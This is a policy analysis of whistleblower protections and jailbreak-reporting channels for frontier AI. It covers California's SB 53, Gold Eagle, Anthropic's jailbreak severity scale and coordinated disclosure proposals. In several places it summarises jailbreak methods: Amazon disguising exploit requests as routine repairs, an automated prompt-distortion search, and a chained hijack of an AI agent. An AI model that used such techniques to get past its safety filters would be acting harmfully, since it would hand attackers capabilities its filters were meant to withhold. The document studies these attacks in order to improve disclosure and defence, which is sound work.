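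SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This includes an engineer who tests whether a model can help with weapons, but probably not a colleague who sells the model or designs its chips.

A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. These protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. They do not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the incident reports. An employee who reported through its website would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, section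 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, leaves that protection in place. The protection is limited for someone reporting on AI, because it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law and it lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

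The Legislature considered protecting more people. In July 2025 the bill covered "employees and contractors" of large developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By September the committee described protections only for employees of frontier developers, and the final law doesn't mention contractors. It also doesn't protect companies that are evaluators, investors or business partners from retaliation.

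Legislators seem to have meant to leave out employees of testing firms, since they removed contractors and wrote other parts of the law as if covered employees work for the developer. A testing firm's employee could still point out that the definition refers to "an employee" without specifying whose. Her job may well be to assess the risk of critical safety incidents, and the developer may have made her firm sign a contract that silences her.

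The Illinois law protects the same kind of employee as California's SB 53 and adds the emergency agency as a recipient of reports. Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois law's anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates for the employee, as going beyond California's, but SB 53 requires the same system. California's protection is easier to enforce because SB 53 lets employees sue, with special rules on evidence and legal fees. The Illinois act creates no right to sue and does not include retaliation among the violations that can bring a fine, so an employee there would have to use the state's general whistleblower law.

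New York's final act contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists a rule against firing employees who flag risks among the four original requirements. The omission matters less because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and individual independent contractors who report their employer's dangerous practices. They don't need to suspect a violation if they reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but they usually have to try to tell the employer first. A self-employed tester may therefore be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

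### Three people with the same warning

Suppose a California developer plans to release a model next week. The model gives expert instructions for making a biological weapon if a user phrases the request in a certain way. A safety engineer at the developer, a contract tester and a cloud company preparing to sell the model all discover this. Since nobody has been harmed, there is no critical safety incident to report on the state's website, so all three write to the Attorney General instead.

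SB 53 was written to protect people such as an engineer who risks her job by reporting on an AI developer she works for. If the developer dismisses her, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, such as giving her the job back while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. The developer may also have to pay her legal fees. She would lose these protections if she gave the same information to a newspaper.

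The tester risks losing future work and being sued over her non-disclosure agreement. Her position depends partly on who employs her. If she works for a testing firm, section 1102.5 may stop the firm from dismissing her, provided she has reason to believe that someone has broken the law. The model's dangerous answers alone may not give her that reason. She would have a better case if the developer had published a misleading statement about the model's risks, which SB 53 forbids. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials also requires a suspected violation of the law.

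California law may treat a self-employed tester as an employee. The state's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. Safety testing may be part of an AI developer's usual business. If a court found that it was, and none of the law's many exceptions applied, SB 53 would probably cover the tester. But she could hardly count on that when deciding whether to report.

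The cloud company's main risk is a claim for breach of contract, which SB 53 does not excuse. The company is not an employee who can be fired, and the developer may be unable to move its computing elsewhere quickly. California's general law offers some protection. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank wrongly suspected a customer of trying to cash a forged cheque and called the police, who handcuffed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a report meant to prompt official action is protected from most lawsuits. The Legislature later removed that protection for knowingly false reports to the police. Courts have been less consistent about applying the protection when the informant had promised confidentiality.

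If one of the cloud company's engineers wrote the letter without permission, section 1102.5 could protect him from his employer, but again only if he suspected a violation. The company itself could decide that reporting was too risky. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", so even a cloud company that trains its own models has no duty to report on someone else's.

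The engineer would also have weaker protection if the danger were like Fable's. Help for a human hacker isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so to be protected she would need to suspect that the developer had violated the act, for example by failing to follow its own safety framework.

### The federal bill and the threat of pre-emption

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whether or not they work on safety. They could tell federal officials, Congress or their own superiors about a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger.

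The contract tester would gain the most from the bill, particularly because a developer could not make her sign away the right. The cloud company would gain nothing, since the bill protects only individuals. The bill is not known to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The administration has opposed state regulation of AI since before New York passed RAISE. A White House order sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Such an order can pressure states but can't repeal their laws. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it doesn't override them either. Congress is not known to have passed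 a law displacing any of the three state laws since October 2026.

California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a Pentagon contract that required secrecy about an incident could prevent a report to the state.

California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that sends nothing to the state. If Congress or a federal agency adopts such a rule, California's emergency office could have to rely on outsiders to learn of incidents that developers reported only to the federal government. New York would require a copy of each federal report at the same time, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required comparable audits.

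## Where a report should go and how its seriousness is judged

The state reporting websites accept reports of incidents, and Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 was not an incident. Amazon's chief executive telephoned senior officials instead, and within about a day the government had to decide how dangerous the finding was. It had no agreed way to measure the danger, and the developer disputed it.

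A better procedure would tell an informant which office to contact and whether to contact the developer first. It would also provide a common way to judge how serious the finding is. An executive order from that month settles a little of this. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would settle more, as would several proposals for coordinated disclosure, which means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling others.

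### Government testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Fable went offline. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". These are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help design a biological weapon.

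A developer could ask officials whether a model still in development qualified. It could then give them access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help them choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access rather than the public launch, so if partners then had the model for another month, the government would have had it for up to 60 days before the public did.

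The length of this period was disputed. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the rest of the text barely changed from a draft Politico published on 22 May.

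The order requires confidentiality and intellectual property protection for whatever a developer shows the government, but it has no equivalent for third parties. A trusted partner may be the first outsider to find a weakness in a new model, but the order doesn't specify whom the partner should inform or protect it for doing so. This was a large omission, because ten days later the administration justified its action against Fable by citing a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes that description.

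### CAISI's agreements and its place in the order

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for testing before and after launch. The institute was to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements are voluntary and cover only the government and the developer, so they don't help a cloud host that has found something to report.

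A government tester can report a flaw privately to the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the agent's session in about half of attempts. CAISI told OpenAI, which said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

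The June order gives CAISI no role by name. The Commerce Department takes part in designing the framework through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, and BGR found that the May draft lacked even this consultation. The order also leaves Commerce out of the named officials the NSA director must consult about which models are covered. But Commerce restricted Fable ten days later, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that judging such risks was CAISI's job. In June, an informant could have argued that the right office was the NSA, CAISI, the Treasury or the export control bureau.

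The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days earlier, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, described the framework for testing models as still developing.

### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order covers flaws that AI models find in other people's software. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search so that companies didn't duplicate each other's scans, then confirm the flaws and decide which repairs were most urgent.

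The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

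CISA gave some of the details in August, when it and the Treasury released the software that receives reports. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan a free software library that handles payments, and the model finds 400 possible flaws. Gold Eagle checks them, removes duplicates and passes on those that meet CISA's standards. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that each of these becomes a case in VINCE, an older system where the finder, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss the repair. Someone who has found a single flaw by traditional means should still report it directly to VINCE, according to CISA guidance quoted in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

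The order describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It doesn't define who may submit a report, and section 2(d) includes no protections for submissions. Protection depends mainly on the 2015 cybersecurity act, whose current extension ends on 11 December. K&L Gates also points companies to the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which can prevent approved submissions from being released in response to public requests or used by regulators.

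The firm also raised a worry about who else would see the reports. Carnegie Mellon University built and ran VINCE through a research centre sponsored by the Pentagon, and such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. Anthropic has promised to take part in Gold Eagle while the Pentagon labels it a supply-chain risk, so it may care a great deal about which department can read what it sends. This may matter less now because CISA planned to replace VINCE with its own system, VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch VINCE-NT on 17 September and require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November.

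Gold Eagle has been taking reports since the summer, and nothing public suggests that it had stopped by early December. There are no known figures for how many reports it has received or how many repairs it has speeded up. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also gives grounds for scepticism, arguing that the 2015 act never delivered what its supporters in Washington claimed it would.

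### Would Gold Eagle take a jailbreak?

The clearinghouse is poorly suited to a report like Amazon's. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or had been planted, so no software maker needed a warning. Their new finding was a way past Anthropic's filters.

CISA may have the legal power to receive a report of a weakness in Fable's filters. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency can by law take reports on security vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", and a vulnerability includes any attribute of software that could help "the defeat of a security control". A weakness in the filters arguably fits that definition. The link to critical infrastructure is harder to show, because the filters run on Anthropic's service rather than in, for example, a power station.

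Even if CISA accepted the case, it would only need to contact Anthropic, which Amazon could do itself. In June, officials needed a judgement of how much the bypass mattered, but Gold Eagle ranks software flaws, not model jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed a way to make that judgement. Software companies have long rated ordinary flaws from 0 to 10 on a common scale called CVSS, but nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks. Developers and governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller version after Fable's return.

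The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are worth knowing about but not dangerous, CJS-4 is for critical ones, and the three levels between them are low, medium and high. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A 4 means that it produces work at an expert's level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
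- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, and one that is public gets the full score.

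If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. An assessor may raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of other programs use to log their activity. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today scores 0 for capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

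### Scoring Amazon's finding

Applying the criteria to what each side has said in public gives roughly these results:

| Criterion | On Anthropic's evidence | On the administration's view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models produced the same results | Up to 4, because the technique opened a model with the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Low: it worked on several flaws but only one kind of task | Medium or high: the same disguise might work on any code |
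| Ease of weaponization | Low: the researchers needed several manual steps | Medium: the steps remain, but the prompts were simple |
| Discoverability | 0 while those who have the paper keep it confidential | High: asking for a routine repair is an obvious thing to try |
| Level | CJS-0, settled by the first criterion | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides differ a little on the last three criteria, and Anthropic's position is weaker there than its final level suggests. In June, according to Axios, its officials told the administration that the jailbreak was "relatively simple", which they meant as reassurance. On Anthropic's own scale, though, a simple technique is worse than a difficult one because more attackers can find and use it. Moussouris's observation that defenders make such requests every day also weakens Anthropic's position, because Amazon's discretion doesn't keep the technique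 secret if thousands of programmers might stumble on it.

None of this affects the result, which depends only on capability gain. Anthropic rates the answers in Amazon's paper, while the officials rate the model behind the filter. Both ratings can be right, because a method that gets past the filter may still produce only answers that add little capability.

Anthropic has the better argument on the scale as written. Capability gain measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, and other models could match this jailbreak's only known outputs. The officials reasonably feared what a refined version might produce, but no published evidence supports that fear. An assessor who scored every jailbreak by the worst version that might follow it would rate nearly all of them critical.

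A fairly small experiment could settle this. Testers could collect 20 flaws that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed, then present each one to Fable as a routine repair, as Amazon's researchers did. If Fable found 15 of them, the technique would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the first score would rise to 3 or 4. If the filters stopped all 20, Anthropic's score of zero would be hard to dispute. CAISI had the access to run this experiment in June, but whether it did is not public.

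The finding also shows that a safeguard can fail outright without raising the score. In its fuller draft, Anthropic puts writing exploits in a "high-risk" category that Fable's classifiers should block. In one of Amazon's tests, the classifiers let Fable write code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, but the score is still 0 because other models would have written the same code. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding whether to take a model offline, but less sense for deciding whether to tell the government. The government might want to know that a filter had failed before anyone used the failure to do something worse.

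### Objections to the scale

Measuring each model against its competitors creates a more general problem. Suppose four developers release models in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last, and someone jailbreaks each of them within a week. Every jailbreak would score low because the previous model could do almost as much, yet attackers would end up far more capable than when they started. California's SB 53 avoids this by counting information as public only if it is available from somewhere other than an AI model. But that rule can overstate the risk, since Haiku's answers would count as a new danger every time another model repeated them.

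Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter, objects that developers control the scale, which they wrote to rate weaknesses in their own products. This gives outsiders the same reason to doubt it as they would have if software companies rated their own flaws. The essay suggests handing the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks and is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws.

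The essay's author discloses that he is a founding member of that OWASP project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS are also represented among its founders, so developers would still be involved if the scale moved there, but they would be joined by people from CISA, the NSA and the standards institute that houses CAISI, who have no product to defend.

Anthropic has partly anticipated the objection. It calls the scale an early draft and has asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. The rule that a level can go up but not down also limits a developer's ability to play down an embarrassing result. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the four scores, and the draft doesn't specify who. If Anthropic scores capability gain as 0, nothing is left to add up. No later version is known to have appeared by early December 2026.

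Amazon's part in the drafting complicates the conflict of interest. Developers share an interest in low scores, since any of them could be the next to lose a product. But Amazon also sells computing power to one of its co-authors, competes with all of them and has already reported one of them to the government, so it may have the most reason of the group to want a scale that an informant can use.

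Severity scores for AI flaws may also share a weakness with CVSS scores for software, which don't include where the flawed program is running or whether anyone is attacking it. According to Resilient Cyber, a recent CISA directive stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines for this reason. The same jailbreak can do far more harm in an AI agent that can change a bank's records than in a shop's chatbot. A cloud host would often know which of these its customers are running, but a developer might not.

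### Who should do the scoring

Four days before Anthropic published its proposal, CNAS suggested that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and variations on it, test it on other companies' models, rate its seriousness and decide who else should know. Testing variations would address the officials' fear about refinement, and testing other models would address Anthropic's complaint. Reproducing the attacks might also have helped officials assess the calls they received from companies in June. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken Fable, but only someone who tried to reproduce each report could know whether they had found six different jailbreaks or the same one.

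The CNAS ratings resemble Anthropic's. They cover how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's extended task, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people could use it. A dangerous answer that was already available elsewhere would rate low, so Amazon's finding might well have rated low on this scale too. The main difference is that the developer would not rate jailbreaks of its own models.

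Two recent cases in the essay show why some scale is necessary. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the model stayed on sale. In June a much narrower jailbreak led to Fable going offline worldwide. The administration could answer that Fable was the more capable model. If so, severity depends on both breadth and capability, a combination that both scales are meant to measure.

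The institute's methods also make secrecy a poor defence. In a technique it published in February, the attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses, randomly distorts the wording until some versions get through, and uses the proportion that succeed as a score. The attacker then adjusts an additional piece of text to raise the score while gradually removing the distortion, until the model answers the requests in normal wording. An attacker who can automate this search doesn't need a leaked copy of Amazon's paper, so confidentiality may offer less protection than Anthropic's scale implies by giving a zero to "kept confidential by a trusted reporter".

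### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

In ordinary software security, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which has mediated between finders and makers since 1988, normally allows 45 days. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The day after Gold Eagle launched, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published a joint guide to running disclosure programmes, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

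Several groups have adapted this practice to AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and others focus on reports of what a model can do rather than of holes in its safeguards. They propose that a government coordinator collect these reports and forward the important ones to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. They also urge Congress to name the coordinator and clarify the law for people reporting from outside government.

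In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and others addressed the problem of independent researchers who find a flaw and don't know where to report it. They proposed a standard report form and asked developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, they also proposed a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

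In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and others suggested that developers reporting on themselves give different recipients different amounts of detail. A government might learn how a dangerous capability works, for example, while competitors learn only that it exists. Third parties could make their own reports safer in the same way, by giving the exact prompts to a CAISI tester, who needs them, but not to a minister who is deciding whether to worry.

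| Proposal | Who reports | Who hears, and in what order | Protection for the informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and others | Developers, evaluators, researchers and government testers | A government coordinator, then whoever can defend against the danger | Clearer law, which Congress would have to pass |
| Longpre and others | Outside researchers and users | The developer, then others affected through a shared centre | Developers' promises not to sue or ban them |
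| Kolt and others | Developers | Government, other developers and outside experts, with different details for each | Limits on who sees sensitive details |
| CNAS | Not specified | CAISI and the NSA, which decide who else is told | None specified |

These proposals don't fully cover a company in Amazon's position. Longpre's promises would protect it from a claim that its tests broke the terms of use, but probably not from a claim that it had revealed what it learned as an investor. O'Brien's coordinator would be the right recipient, but it doesn't exist. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit Fable jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for many companies, and has promised to monitor its main channels at all hours. This provides a good place to send the developer's copy of a report, but there is still no fixed place to send the government's copy.

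### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

China has a rule that brings the government in almost immediately, and its best-known test involved Alibaba Cloud. On 24 November 2021, a member of the company's security team privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, about the Log4Shell flaw. Apache's volunteers began working on a fix. The flaw became public around 9 December, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it learned of the flaw that day from someone other than Alibaba Cloud.

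Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, according to the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was and promised to improve.

Rules in force since that September required companies to tell the ministry within two days about flaws in their own products. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, although its services used it, so it is debatable whether the deadline applied. The rules also restricted sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners, but they made an exception for the product's maker, so Alibaba was allowed to tell Apache. Its offence was therefore failing to tell the ministry for 15 days, and it could have avoided the penalty by telling both Apache and the ministry on 24 November.

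By the usual standards of software security, Alibaba had done the right thing. Only Apache could repair Log4j, and anyone else who learned of the flaw before it was repaired might have leaked it. A government may also want to use a flaw while it remains unrepaired. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with bodies connected to China's main intelligence service.

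American informants might have a milder version of the same worry. The US government has said that disclosing a new flaw is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", so it keeps some flaws for its own use. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and defends American systems, and both the order and the CNAS proposal give it a central role. A company that found a way to make Fable write attack code might prefer to send the details to CAISI, which has no hackers who could use them.

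### Developer first or government first

Someone who finds a jailbreak in a released model should usually tell the developer first. Only the developer can change the filters, and it can often correct the finder's mistakes. For example, if officials had received Anthropic's comparison with eight other models along with Amazon's paper, they would at least have had to explain why the comparison didn't reassure them. A private report also gives the developer less reason to treat the finder as an enemy.

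The argument for telling the government first is that a developer can dismiss a report, as officials believed Anthropic was doing, and can't protect the people a model might harm. If an evaluator learns that an unreleased model can break into the software that runs water treatment plants, a filter helps only until someone gets past it or steals the weights. The software still needs to be fixed, and the government is better placed than the developer to organise that. It therefore makes little sense to tell the government after the developer when the report concerns a dangerous capability, as opposed to a hole in a safeguard.

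A short deadline would address most of the concern about jailbreaks. The finder could send the developer a written report, allow 72 hours for an answer, then send both to CAISI. The 45 days allowed for software would be far too long for a product that millions of people can reach through a web page. In June, when officials described the research to Anthropic only orally, a single document that Amazon, Anthropic and the government could all read would have mattered more than a deadline.

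If an attack is under way, or the finder suspects that the developer has been hiding the problem, the finder should tell the developer and the authorities at the same time, without the usual wait. The finder may judge this wrongly, and a rival of the developer has a motive to see an emergency where there isn't one. CAISI could discourage that by asking every finder who doesn't wait to explain why in writing.

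If the officials' fears are justified, attackers could use the model for three more days before the deadline. The developer can reduce that risk by switching off the affected feature while it investigates. A developer that refuses should expect officials to give its answer less weight.
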